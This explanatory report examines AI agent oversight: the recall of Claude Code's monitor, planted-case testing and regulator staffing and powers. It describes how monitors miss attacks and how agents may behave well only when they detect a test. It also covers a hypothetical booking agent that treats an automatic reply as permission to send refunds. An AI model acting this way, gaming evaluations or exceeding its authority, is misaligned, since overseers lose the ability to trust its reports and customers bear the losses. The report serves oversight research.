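Backslash Security, which sells security products, accepts that the monitor in Claude Code is better than routine human approval but asks whether anyone should trust AI to secure AI. The monitor has run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which Claude model was doing the work. Models with similar training may misread the same vague instruction or accept the same forged document as real, as the shop agent and its chief executive did. A capable agent might also behave well only when it expects to be checked.

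Published miss rates for this one product vary enormously with the test.

| What the monitor had to catch | Share it missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes (Anthropic's test) | 17% | 0.4%, on real traffic |
| Dangerous commands placed in testers' sessions | 11% | Not given |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not given |
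| Ambiguous server-maintenance tasks (outside test) | 81% | 19.8% |

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the last of these tests. The test used 128 scenarios built around four chores, such as cleaning up old branches of code or restarting a service. The scenarios varied in how precisely the user had specified the task, how much an action could affect, and how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions, of which 142 counted as unsafe. The monitor stopped 27 of those 142.

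Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the judging model, because earlier rules had already let the other 93 through. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were among those 93. These 51 never reached the model, so a better model would not have caught them, but sending it more of the actions might have.

The 81 percent figure is still not a fair estimate for ordinary work, because the testers chose cases where it was unclear what the user had authorised. Claude Opus labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, with some human checking, so the labels may have the same blind spots. Anthropic has since changed the monitor.

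The usual reply to the objection is that a monitor doesn't have to be fully independent to be useful. It has to fail on different cases from the agent and do better than the realistic alternative. The experiment with paid testers supports the second point. The monitor blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the monitor allowed.

Monitors also miss some attacks because they lack information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the earlier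 version had caught. Its miss rate across both sets of attacks was 7 percent, which Anthropic cautions does not apply to real traffic.

Two of Anthropic's other results give only limited evidence that the monitor helps. With the monitor on, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three of its models. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even with all permission checks off, so the test shows little about what the monitor adds. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the monitor. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

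Adding a person does not guarantee an independent check either. In the experiment, testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the monitor blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the monitor to catch seem to have been hard for people too. Having these testers review the commands the monitor let through would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110.

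The evidence favours monitors over routine approval, though most of it comes from the company that makes the monitor. There is much less evidence on agents that try to deceive their monitor. Deployers can rely less on any one model by using a monitor from a different developer, adding checks that involve no model, such as a refund cap, and keeping careful human review for a few decisions. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

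### What a public body should check

An oversight body can find out whether a deployer's arrangements would catch a harmful decision among a billion, even though it cannot read them all. It can measure the share of planted test cases that are caught, the completeness of the logs, and response times.

A tester plants cases by inserting known harmful actions into ordinary traffic in a form that cannot take effect, then counts how many the monitor flags and how many reach a person who acts on them. The test does not need many cases. If the monitor flags 90 of 100, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its recall is 83 to 94 percent. If it flags 360 of 400, the interval is 87 to 93 percent. The choice of cases matters more than the number, as the miss rates of Claude Code's monitor show. A body that plants only crude attacks will overstate recall. It should also keep its cases secret, as Apollo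 did with its second set, or the company can tune its monitor to pass them.

To check whether logs are complete, an inspector can start from a record that the agent does not control. At the airline, this could be the bank's list of refunds. The inspector draws 300 at random and looks for each one in the agent's log. If all 300 are there, the rule of three suggests that less than 1 percent of refunds are missing from the log.

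An oversight body should separately measure how long it takes for an action to be flagged, for the flag to reach a person, and for that person to stop the agent. In UK AISI's July incident, staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came about three days after the activity began.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed three measures: coverage (how much activity a company monitors), latency (how quickly it does so) and escalation rate (how often it flags something). For August, Anthropic reported that it monitored all activity before execution, that checks usually took seconds, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

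Publishing such figures regularly would help, but none of them measures recall. A monitor that blocks one decision in 47,000 may be watching well-behaved agents, or it may be missing nearly all misbehavior. Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave, which may well be true, but the block rate cannot confirm it. The rate is also hard to reconcile with the 0.4 percent false-positive rate of Claude Code's monitor, which would by itself produce at least one block in about 250 actions. Anthropic may be using a different monitor on its platform or counting decisions differently, and an inspector would have to ask the company to find out.

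Such results go out of date whenever the company changes the agent or the monitor. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions, and Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about supervision after the fact. Planted cases address these concerns better than an annual inspection because an oversight body can keep adding a few to the traffic all year.

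### A list of problems from NIST

No official standard specifies how much recall is enough. The nearest US government document is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI. It draws on three workshops from 2025 and 87 papers to divide monitoring into six categories. The examples below apply these categories to the booking agent.

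| Category | What it measures | Example at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct booking changes since the last model update |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Failed calls to the payment tool |
| Human factors | Quality and openness in dealings with people | Whether customers understand the fee before they agree |
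| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Responses to instructions planted on hotel websites |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Refunds paid within the legal time limit |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of customers fare worse |

Most of the document covers obstacles to monitoring. Logs are hard to collect and combine when a system's components run in separate places. People cannot keep up with live monitoring as deployments grow. Participants did not know what they should do after a monitor found an anomaly. Correct labels for real traffic often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist, which is a good reason to measure recall on planted cases, where the tester knows the answer. Monitoring can also invade privacy, and a deployer's promises to its business customers may prevent it from sharing logs. An oversight body can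 partly avoid these last two problems by running its checks on the deployer's premises and taking away only the counts.

Rao and colleagues leave open who should do the monitoring, how often, and how to combine automated checks with human ones, so an inspector can use the categories as a checklist but not to decide whether a company has failed. The workshops and literature search ended by June 2025, before most of the incidents and figures discussed here, but the 2026 figures suggest that human review has become harder to scale.

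### Knowing whose agent it was

Monitoring inside one company doesn't help outsiders who find an unknown agent in their own systems. An agent identifier is a label that links actions to a particular agent and to whoever is responsible for it. It could let a payment company distinguish an airline's agent from a customer's, or let an investigator connect logs from several firms.

According to Rao and colleagues, the use of identifiers is not yet standardised or mature. One proposal they cite would extend OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for authorising access to online services, to give agents their own credentials. Watermarks, hidden marks in AI-generated text, are less promising because a hostile user can easily remove them. Identifiers also carry a privacy risk. A label may reveal nothing about an agent's user by itself, but an incident report that adds times and details of the agent's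 activity could identify the user.

Identifiers work best for agents whose operators want others to recognise them. A bank could encourage operators to use identifiers by refusing payments from any agent without one. Such a rule would not have stopped the agents that entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials, because they looked like its own users.

### Regulators with agents of their own

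The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, is developing a framework for agents in finance that will cover their identity and the authority people delegate to them. The FCA also plans to use agents itself and become an "agentic regulator", according to a National Law Review (2026) report on a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer.

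The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) receives a billion rows of data a day and wants to find market abuse faster. One of its AI agents, the "market first responder", will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. The FCA is also building AI tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that join its anti-money-laundering remit in 2028. It wants to give human supervisors more time for complex cases.

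Other British authorities have similar plans. The Competition and Markets Authority already scans public tenders for signs that bidders have colluded, and it is developing agents to detect harm to consumers. It says such technology complements its legal and economic analysis rather than replacing it. The Serious Fraud Office is putting £8.3 million of extra funding into proactive intelligence and plans a new AI roadmap.

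Most of these tools monitor companies and markets, whether or not those companies use AI agents. Like any monitor, they can raise more false alarms than true ones when real problems are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of the 9,000 firms have a real problem, and that the FCA's agent has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate (all three percentages are invented). It would flag 81 firms with a problem and about 446 without one, so about 85 percent of the flagged firms would have done nothing wrong. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a short query, but not if it leads to a formal investigation.

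The Mills Review, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of how AI may change retail finance, recommended that the regulator use agents for supervision and set its tolerances and thresholds so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking. To set them, the FCA will need to know how often its agents are wrong. It could plant false transactions in its own data and count how many its agents find, then have staff review a random sample of the firms the agents cleared.

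## How does specialist staffing for agents differ from general technology-policy staffing?

An agent specialist can personally test an agent, analyse its transcripts or investigate its failures. Most technology-policy officials are generalists, skilled in law, policy or administration across many technologies. The FCA, for example, will need staff who can design a test that plants false transactions in its own data, judge whether the test was fair and work out why an agent missed some of the transactions. Few technology-policy officials have done anything like this. Oversight needs both specialists and generalists, and a job title containing "AI" doesn't show which a government has hired.

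### Two adverts for jobs in AI oversight

In January 2026 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on its own use of technology, was seeking an expert in digital governance and risk to set up and run a committee on risky uses of AI in the public service. iTnews' *DTA seeks federal AI oversight committee lead* reports that the appointee would contribute to data on how agencies adopt AI and advise ministers and senior officials through correspondence, briefings and other communications. Seven other vacancies covered areas such as policy, data analysis, training and strategic communications. None of the duties iTnews describes involves running an AI system to see what it does.

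The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert that closed in August 2026, also describes a management role. The manager plans the work of the team that tests agents, removes obstacles and deals with partners across government. The manager is also accountable for whether the team's research meets rigorous empirical standards, and should be ready to recommend stopping weak work. Applicants do not have to be machine-learning researchers, but they must be fluent enough in frontier AI (the most capable current systems) to talk with technical staff all day and hold their own view of what makes a good experiment.

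This manager works with specialists. According to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for security experts and software engineers, the team's daily work includes building cyber ranges, testing models before release and checking unusual behaviour such as cheating in evaluations. The institute's *Cyber Security researcher* advert requires every candidate to be able to evaluate frontier systems as they come out.

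UK AISI also selects people differently from most public employers. Applicants for the manager's job complete a take-home exercise and then discuss it with someone who already does the job. The exercise tests programme management, but an applicant who could not follow the technical work would probably struggle in the discussion. By contrast, Pahlka (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, told the US Senate that 90 percent of openly advertised federal jobs relied solely on a personnel generalist reading the résumé and applicants rating their own skills. Neither method would show whether an applicant had tested agents or only read about them.

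The Australian agency may have hired the right kind of person, because its committee does a different job. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June that six senior officials would give agencies non-binding advice on high-risk or unusually sensitive uses of AI before deployment. Organising such a committee takes administrative skill, and a security researcher might do it badly. The members include the Privacy Commissioner, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the head of Australia's AI Safety Institute, so the committee can draw on more technical knowledge than a reader would expect from the advert.

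However, the committee reviews serious incidents only after the agency concerned has finished its response and repairs. By then the agency may have reset the system and deleted the transcripts. Someone has to tell agencies beforehand what to keep, and a governance expert who has never investigated an agent may not know.

Technology-policy fellowships fall between these two kinds of job. In the United States, the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in AI and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress. Many fellows could probably read a transcript, but their hosts mostly need them to brief colleagues, draft legislation and prepare hearings. A fellow can help a senator ask an AI company for the right records, but the office still needs people with the time and computing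 power to analyse them, and the fellow's term may have ended by then.

### Which decisions each role can make alone

An evaluation engineer builds the environments used to test agents. Built In's *Cybersecurity Engineer*, a repost of a UK AISI advert, describes one such job, designing cyber ranges and other challenges. An engineer is qualified to judge whether a test is broken, but not whether the law allows a regulator to demand the developer's own test. The table shows a reasonable way to divide such decisions in a body that both tests and regulates agents.

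| Role | Can decide alone | Needs someone else to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Whether the test works, and whether a failed run was the agent's fault | Whether this risk deserves the money |
| Security researcher | Whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how | Whether the body may try it on a live system |
| Statistician | How many runs a claim needs, and what the results support | Whether the tasks resemble real use |
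| Incident investigator | Which records to examine first, and what sequence of events they support | Who is legally responsible |
| Programme manager | The order of work, and when to escalate a delay | Whether a disputed technical finding is right |
| Lawyer | Which duties apply to the company, and which powers the body has | Whether the records the company sends answer the question |
| Policy officer | Whom to consult, and which options to put to the head of the body | Whether the evidence supports each option |

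The head of the body decides whether an agent may stay on the market, using findings from people in several of the roles in the table. A small authority can combine some roles. For example, a security researcher could learn to investigate incidents fairly quickly, since the two jobs require many of the same skills. But few people could do the work of both the lawyer and the evaluation engineer.

### A developer reports that its agent stays within scope

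Suppose the developer of the airline's booking agent files a report with a regulator. According to the report, the agent took no action outside its authorised scope in 2,000 test runs, and a monitor checked every action. (The company and all the figures in this example are invented.)

A careful generalist can learn a lot from the report. They can check that the version tested is the version on sale, that the numbers add up, and that any omitted runs are explained. They can compare the tools used in the test with the airline's advertising. If the airline advertises automatic refunds but the agent had no refund tool in the test, the report omits the riskiest thing the agent does. They can look for customer complaints that contradict the claim. They can even apply the rule of three, by which no violations in 2,000 runs supports a true rate below 0.15 percent.

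That figure assumes that the runs are independent and that the monitor recognises every violation. Only a specialist can check these assumptions. A specialist might find that the test files contain 40 scenarios, each run 50 times. If the agent behaves in nearly the same way each time it meets the same scenario, the 2,000 runs provide little more evidence than 40 would. With no violations in 40 scenarios, the developer can claim only that the agent would go wrong in fewer than about 7 percent of scenarios of this kind. The evidence supports a figure between 0.15 and 7 percent, depending on how much the agent's behaviour varies between repeats.

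The specialist then plants 50 known violations in the logs, and the monitor flags 30 of them, a recall of 60 percent. Even if all 2,000 runs were independent, the limit would rise from 0.15 to 0.25 percent (3 / (2,000 × 0.6)).

Reading a sample of transcripts reveals a different problem. In several runs, the agent asked whether it could send a refund to a new card, and the scaffold sent an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. The agent sent the money, and the developer counted the refund as authorised, so a generalist with only the summary would see no unauthorised refunds. A specialist would know to look for this because GPT-6 Astra took a similar stock reply as permission in the simulation by Souly and colleagues.

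In other runs, the agent said that the customer seemed to be simulated. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, for a team that studies such problems, warns that safety claims become unreliable if models can detect and game evaluations. The specialist can't prove that noticing the test made the agent behave well, but they can ask for a more realistic test.

The regulator's lawyer has to establish whether the regulator may demand these files. Its powers depend partly on whether the agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act, and a booking agent probably doesn't. Classification is often hard, though. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. They give the example of an agent that analyses leases, which might become high-risk if used in litigation, where its work resembles evaluating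 evidence for a court. An authority may examine a system even if its provider has classified it as not high-risk.

An action can also be within scope and still illegal. The airline might authorise its agent to read notes on passengers' medical needs when deciding whom to move to another flight. A security researcher would find no violation, because the agent used only the permissions it had, but the airline may have had no right to give it access to those notes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws that agent providers may have to follow alongside the AI Act, including the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. The lawyer also has to decide whether the regulator may show confidential transcripts to an outside expert, and what penalty applies if the report turns out to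 be false.

The lawyer and the specialist have to write the records request together. If the lawyer asks for "all relevant test results", the developer can send another summary. The specialist knows to ask for the list of scenarios, the complete transcripts, the output of each tool and the scaffold's automatic replies.

Whether to make the request is partly a policy question. If the airline caps refunds at $200 and corrects mistakes quickly, the regulator could reasonably accept weak evidence for now and require a better test with the next update. It should be less willing to wait if the agent can also send passport details to other companies. A policy officer is well placed to make this recommendation if someone has explained what can and cannot be concluded from the 2,000 runs.

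### Does the AI Act require agent specialists?

Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce the Act to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing". The required expertise also covers cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights, risks to health and safety, and the relevant standards and laws (European Commission, *Article 70*, official text as amended to July 2026).

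The article does not mention agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that they need no separate category because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. On that reading, "AI technologies" includes agents, so an authority that supervises agents must understand them in depth.

Even so, a country could comply without employing anyone who has tested an agent. The article does not mention testing, transcript analysis or incident investigation, and an official can understand a technology in depth without being able to build a working evaluation. It also doesn't specify how many staff would be "sufficient". The words "permanently available" seem to rule out an authority that only calls in consultants after something has gone wrong, but they don't clearly require the staff to be employees. Since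 hardly anyone is expert in everything on the list, the most natural reading is that the staff must have these skills between them, which is close to requiring a mixed team.

A larger gap is that Article 70(3)'s competence requirement binds only national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* states that the AI Office can now enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, including models inside agents. Gardhouse and colleagues add that, under a 2026 amendment, the AI Office is also responsible for systems whose maker developed the underlying model. These seem to include Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. The requirement therefore does not apply to the body with the main responsibility for some of the best-known agents, although the AI Office still needs national authorities for coercive measures on their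 territory.

The AI Office employs technology specialists alongside lawyers, economists and policy analysts. But Gardhouse and colleagues find it unclear how the office's regulation and safety units divide responsibility for agents, and they argue that people who can evaluate agents are even scarcer than other AI experts. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and the AI Office has invited bids from outside contractors to evaluate agents' safety and security.

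Enforcement of Article 70(3) is mild. Each country assesses its own needs every year and reports to the Commission every two years on whether its authorities have adequate money and staff. The Commission passes this information to a board, which may make recommendations. The next reports are due by 2 August 2027, four months before the first high-risk duties apply. A country could make its report much more informative by stating how many of its staff have run an agent evaluation themselves.

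### An argument that goes back to 1968

British governments have argued about specialists and generalists for over half a century. The best-known attack on the generalist is the Fulton Committee's *The Civil Service* (1968), which complained that the service still idealised the "gifted layman", who moved often between unrelated jobs and was expected to take a practical view of any subject. Key officials rarely stayed in a job for more than two or three years. Scientists and engineers often worked in separate hierarchies, while generalist administrators kept control of policy and finance. People cynically called this principle "the expert on tap, but not on top", as a member of the committee's consultancy group later recalled in the New Statesman.

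The complaint about short postings applies especially to staff who work on agents. An official who stays for two years may see several generations of models and never learn which test results to distrust. An official who learned in 2025 how large a computing budget a cybersecurity test needs would have had the wrong figure by March 2026. Some of this knowledge can be written in a handbook, but much of it comes from running tests that go wrong.

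Although the Fulton Committee partly sided with specialists, it found that many were equipped only to practise their own specialism and that too few had training in management. It praised the civil service's integrity and impartiality, and thought that "imaginative humanity sometimes matters more than tidy efficiency". Its guiding principle was to look at the job first and then decide what skills it needed. That principle supports hiring a security researcher for a cyber range and an administrator for a review committee.

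According to a Times Higher Education review of *The Official History of the British Civil Service*, the historian Rodney Lowe is scathing about the quality of the Fulton report. The reviewer adds that the civil service was a handy scapegoat when Britain's economy lagged behind its neighbours'. Lord Simey, a member of the committee, entered a reservation on the chapter containing its main criticisms. The report is a committee's diagnosis and can't show that specialists would have made better decisions.

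Later governments tried to reform the system. Public Finance's *Whitehall opens door to specialist generalists* describes a scheme that sorted civil service jobs into policy, corporate services and operational delivery, with more professional training. In 2016 the minister Matt Hancock announced, "Gone are the days of the gifted amateur." *Specialists welcome* (Donaldson, 2016) reports that Hancock still worried that officials changed jobs too often to build expertise, a complaint the Fulton Committee had made nearly 50 years earlier. The old habits may have survived through inertia, but ministers may also have still valued generalists' work.

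Specialists are better placed than general technology-policy staff to judge evidence about agents. Someone who saw only scores or summaries would have missed both the broken download task in the joint testing exercise and the falsified records in the Hugging Face case.

Generalists are well suited to legal work and co-ordination. The shop agents' onion contract looked harmless until someone who knew of a 1958 law read it. An incident involving an airline, a bank and a model developer may concern three regulators, each with its own powers and confidentiality rules, and someone has to co-ordinate their response.

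It is less certain that generalists have a better sense of proportion. Specialists who spend every day making agents fail may overrate the danger of ordinary use, but they can also underrate risks. In July, UK AISI's specialists left the agents' internet connection open because earlier models had caused no trouble. An outsider might have asked why the test needed access to the live internet and whether anyone was watching. That is a good reason to have people who didn't design a test review its risks, whether or not they are generalists.

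The argument about distance from industry is the hardest of these to settle. Many people who can test agents have worked for AI companies or may want to later, and public testers depend on the same companies for early access to models. Career officials usually have fewer such ties, but those who can't check a developer's claim also depend on the developer, because they need it to explain the claim. Rules on shareholdings, gifts and later employment can limit a specialist's conflicts of interest, but no similar rule would enable a generalist to check the booking agent's 2,000 runs.

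### What officials in six German agencies described

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) provides some evidence on how public organisations currently divide this work. It combines a literature review with interviews of six German officials, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipal agency. The researchers recruited all six through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz co-ordinated. They asked how the agencies govern digital projects, then considered whether those arrangements would work for AI agents.

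Established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Separate units or individual officers handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they had considerable power, including the power to veto projects. Only one official described a body with formal authority specifically over AI.

Project teams consulted compliance units at set points, such as when they started a project, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Oversight generally stopped after a unit approved the project. Officials often described the relationship as adversarial, and some said teams censored themselves or cut back their plans before consulting a compliance unit. Staff outside the digital units had few digital skills and heavy workloads, so they saw supervising an imperfect tool as another burden.

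Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would make these problems worse. If every new tool or permission needs a separate approval, an agent that changes weekly will generate more requests than specialist units can handle. They recommend moving much of the daily oversight to the departments that use the agents, with central co-ordination and some continued central oversight. The specialist units could still test agents before deployment and audit them from time to time.

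The study covers only six officials, all of whom had chosen to take a course on AI, so they may have been more frustrated with existing procedures than their colleagues were. It has no findings on how an agency supervised an agent, so its conclusion about agents is an inference from other digital projects, though a sensible one. The study also concerns agencies that oversee their own systems, whereas a regulator has good reason to stay independent of a private company it examines. Some friction may even show that a veto works, but the veto fails if a project team hides part of its plan to avoid it.

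Some agencies crossed these boundaries with steering teams, in which experts from several functions managed a project together, and others with informal networks of AI specialists from different units. Officials who took part in these arrangements reported more successful projects and smoother oversight.

### Do mixed teams solve the problem?

A mixed team puts the specialist, the lawyer and the policy officer on the same case from the start. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes call for agency lawyers to work closely with in-house AI engineers. In one of their examples, a lawyer writes questions that test how a language model interprets a legal duty, and an engineer automates the test so that they can run it many times and collect more than a handful of anecdotes. The engineer would still need the lawyer to identify which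 interpretations were wrong. Both work for Norm Ai, an AI company, and want regulation that encourages the adoption of AI, but their example doesn't depend on that aim.

Investigations of agents provide some support for combining different kinds of expertise. OpenAI credited this with finding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and saw a need for it again after the Hugging Face attack. Both examples concern technical experts, so they are weaker evidence for adding lawyers and policy officers.

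People who work together may still misunderstand each other. Pahlka describes how Jez Humble, a technologist at the US government's digital consultancy 18F, tried to buy cloud computing, which charges customers for the capacity they use. The contracting officer could not request bids without a fixed quantity. After more than two hours of explanations, he told Humble that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. The officer wanted to help, and Humble eventually bought the service, though on worse terms than a private company would get. Pahlka mainly blames the purchasing rules. A mixed team can work around such rules only if someone on it has the authority to change them or make an exception.

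A regulator could have the same conversation about agents. A procurement officer might ask how many tests a contract should include, but the evaluator can't know until the first runs show how much the agent's behaviour varies. Someone like UK AISI's technical programme manager could help, because they understand why the evaluator can't give a number yet and can write a plan with a budget and a review date.

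Authority matters at least as much as communication. A team can include an excellent evaluator and still overrule them without explanation, which would bring back the arrangement the Fulton Committee criticised. But a specialist with a veto over the final decision would be making judgements about law and cost that belong to others. A reasonable compromise is to let specialists control the statement of what the evidence supports. In the booking agent's case, the decision-maker would receive the range of 0.15 to 7 percent in the specialist's own words. They could still allow the agent to stay in use, but would have to write down why.

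None of this evidence compares a mixed team with other arrangements on the same task. A regulator could make the comparison by planting known faults in several reports like the one the booking agent's developer filed. The faults could include a missing tool, repeated scenarios or a permission the airline had no right to give. Generalists, specialists and mixed teams would then review the reports separately, with the same total hours of work. If the mixed teams found no more faults than the specialists did, it would be hard to justify putting a lawyer on every case from the start.

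## How much specialist capacity do governments have now?

A regulator would need spare specialists to run that comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute employs over 100 technical staff, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models and can fine companies that refuse, but its safety unit has only about 40 people. The US centre that tests AI systems has an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its results.

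The UK figures below come from the AI Security Institute and the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science ministry that housed it. Most of the US figures come from an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). For the EU, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the Commission's answer to a member of the European Parliament, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gives a lower count for the safety unit.

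| | UK AISI | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Technical staff plus policy, operations and strategy teams | Very small, with an acting director (November 2026) | More than 140 (mid-2026) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (March 2026) | A pending bill would cap the number of top experts | Most of a safety unit of 36 to just over 40 (mid-2026) |
| Money and computing | £66 million a year and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion (June 2026); £120 million more announced in October | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Five members of the European Parliament warned in May 2026 that resources lag behind its tasks |
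| Access to models | By agreement, including before release; interrupted in September 2026 and restored in October | By agreement, including before release (August 2026) | On demand since 2 August 2026 |
| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines |

Other countries also contribute to this work. Singapore led part of the joint testing exercise in 2025, and the head of Australia's AI Safety Institute sits on the committee that advises Australian agencies on risky uses of AI. Japan, South Korea, the EU, the UK and the US belong to an international network that is developing shared evaluation methods. A small institute can save a lot of effort by using a test that another country has already debugged, but it still needs someone who can run it and read the transcripts.

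### Figures that seem to conflict

The Commission says the EU's safety unit has more than 40 people, while The Next Web reported 36 a few days before the office's new powers took effect. The gap doesn't matter for most purposes, and may come from counting on different dates or treating temporary staff differently. The Commission also says that a majority of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. That could mean as few as 21 people, some of whom may never have tested an agent.

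Counts of the EU AI Office's total staff range from 125 to about 165, and the Commission's own figure is more than 140. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, about four times as many as the present safety unit has.

Reported budgets for the UK institute look inconsistent because some are annual and others cover several years. The institute receives £66 million a year (roughly $85 million), which fits the Associated Press's statement that the US centre gets about an eighth as much. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government's 2025 spending plans gave the institute £240 million, enough for about three and a half years at the current rate. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious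 plan for AI* announced another £120 million. The combined £360 million is probably the source of the much larger total in some reports. The Treasury did not say how many years the new money covers, but if it covers three, the institute's budget would rise to about £106 million a year.

The £1.5 billion is the value of a national computing programme to which the institute has priority access, so it should not be counted as part of the institute's budget. The programme's machines are more useful for research and for testing models that anyone can download than for testing the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those models run on machines that the companies control, and the government cannot run them on a public supercomputer without the model files.

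### The EU has the powers and the UK has the testers

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require technical documentation and other records. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using the company's interface or the source code, and appoint experts from its Scientific Panel of outside advisers. Under Article 93, it can demand corrections and, in extreme cases, restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion.

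The office used the first of these powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent binding requests on 29 August about safety, security, external evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients. Separate requests about training data and copyright went to more than 30 firms.

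An office mainly needs legal skill to send such a request, but it needs specialists to judge the reply. A truthful reply can still make testing look more extensive than it was, as when the booking agent's developer reported 2,000 clean runs that turned out to be 40 scenarios repeated 50 times each. An office with few evaluators can check only a handful of replies that closely and has to trust much of the rest.

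Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened its first formal case within months of the rules taking effect, although none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. But it had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases. The comparison suggests that the AI Office could open investigations quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the office could finish them.

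Before August the office had no legal powers and depended on companies' goodwill. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog. It is too early to tell how much the new powers will help, because asking for documents is much easier than testing a model.

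The UK is in the opposite position. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that UK AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (republished in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). This arrangement has produced a lot, including the findings on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI let the institute test before release. A company that risked a fine might have been slower to hand over the model.

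The arrangement nearly broke down in September 2026, though neither the institute nor the companies seem to have caused this. The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of Mythos from the institute without giving a reason. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

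The US had reversed its decision by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models before release (carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the US action as a block on all testing bodies outside the US. The earlier account, which a British official confirmed, describes a request that covered only models the US had not yet reviewed. In practice, the institute's access depended for about three weeks on a US decision that its 100 technical staff could not change.

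A British law requiring access would have helped less than it seems, because American companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments. They could have resolved this by delaying the release in the UK. The EU could face the same problem, although its larger market gives companies more reason to comply.

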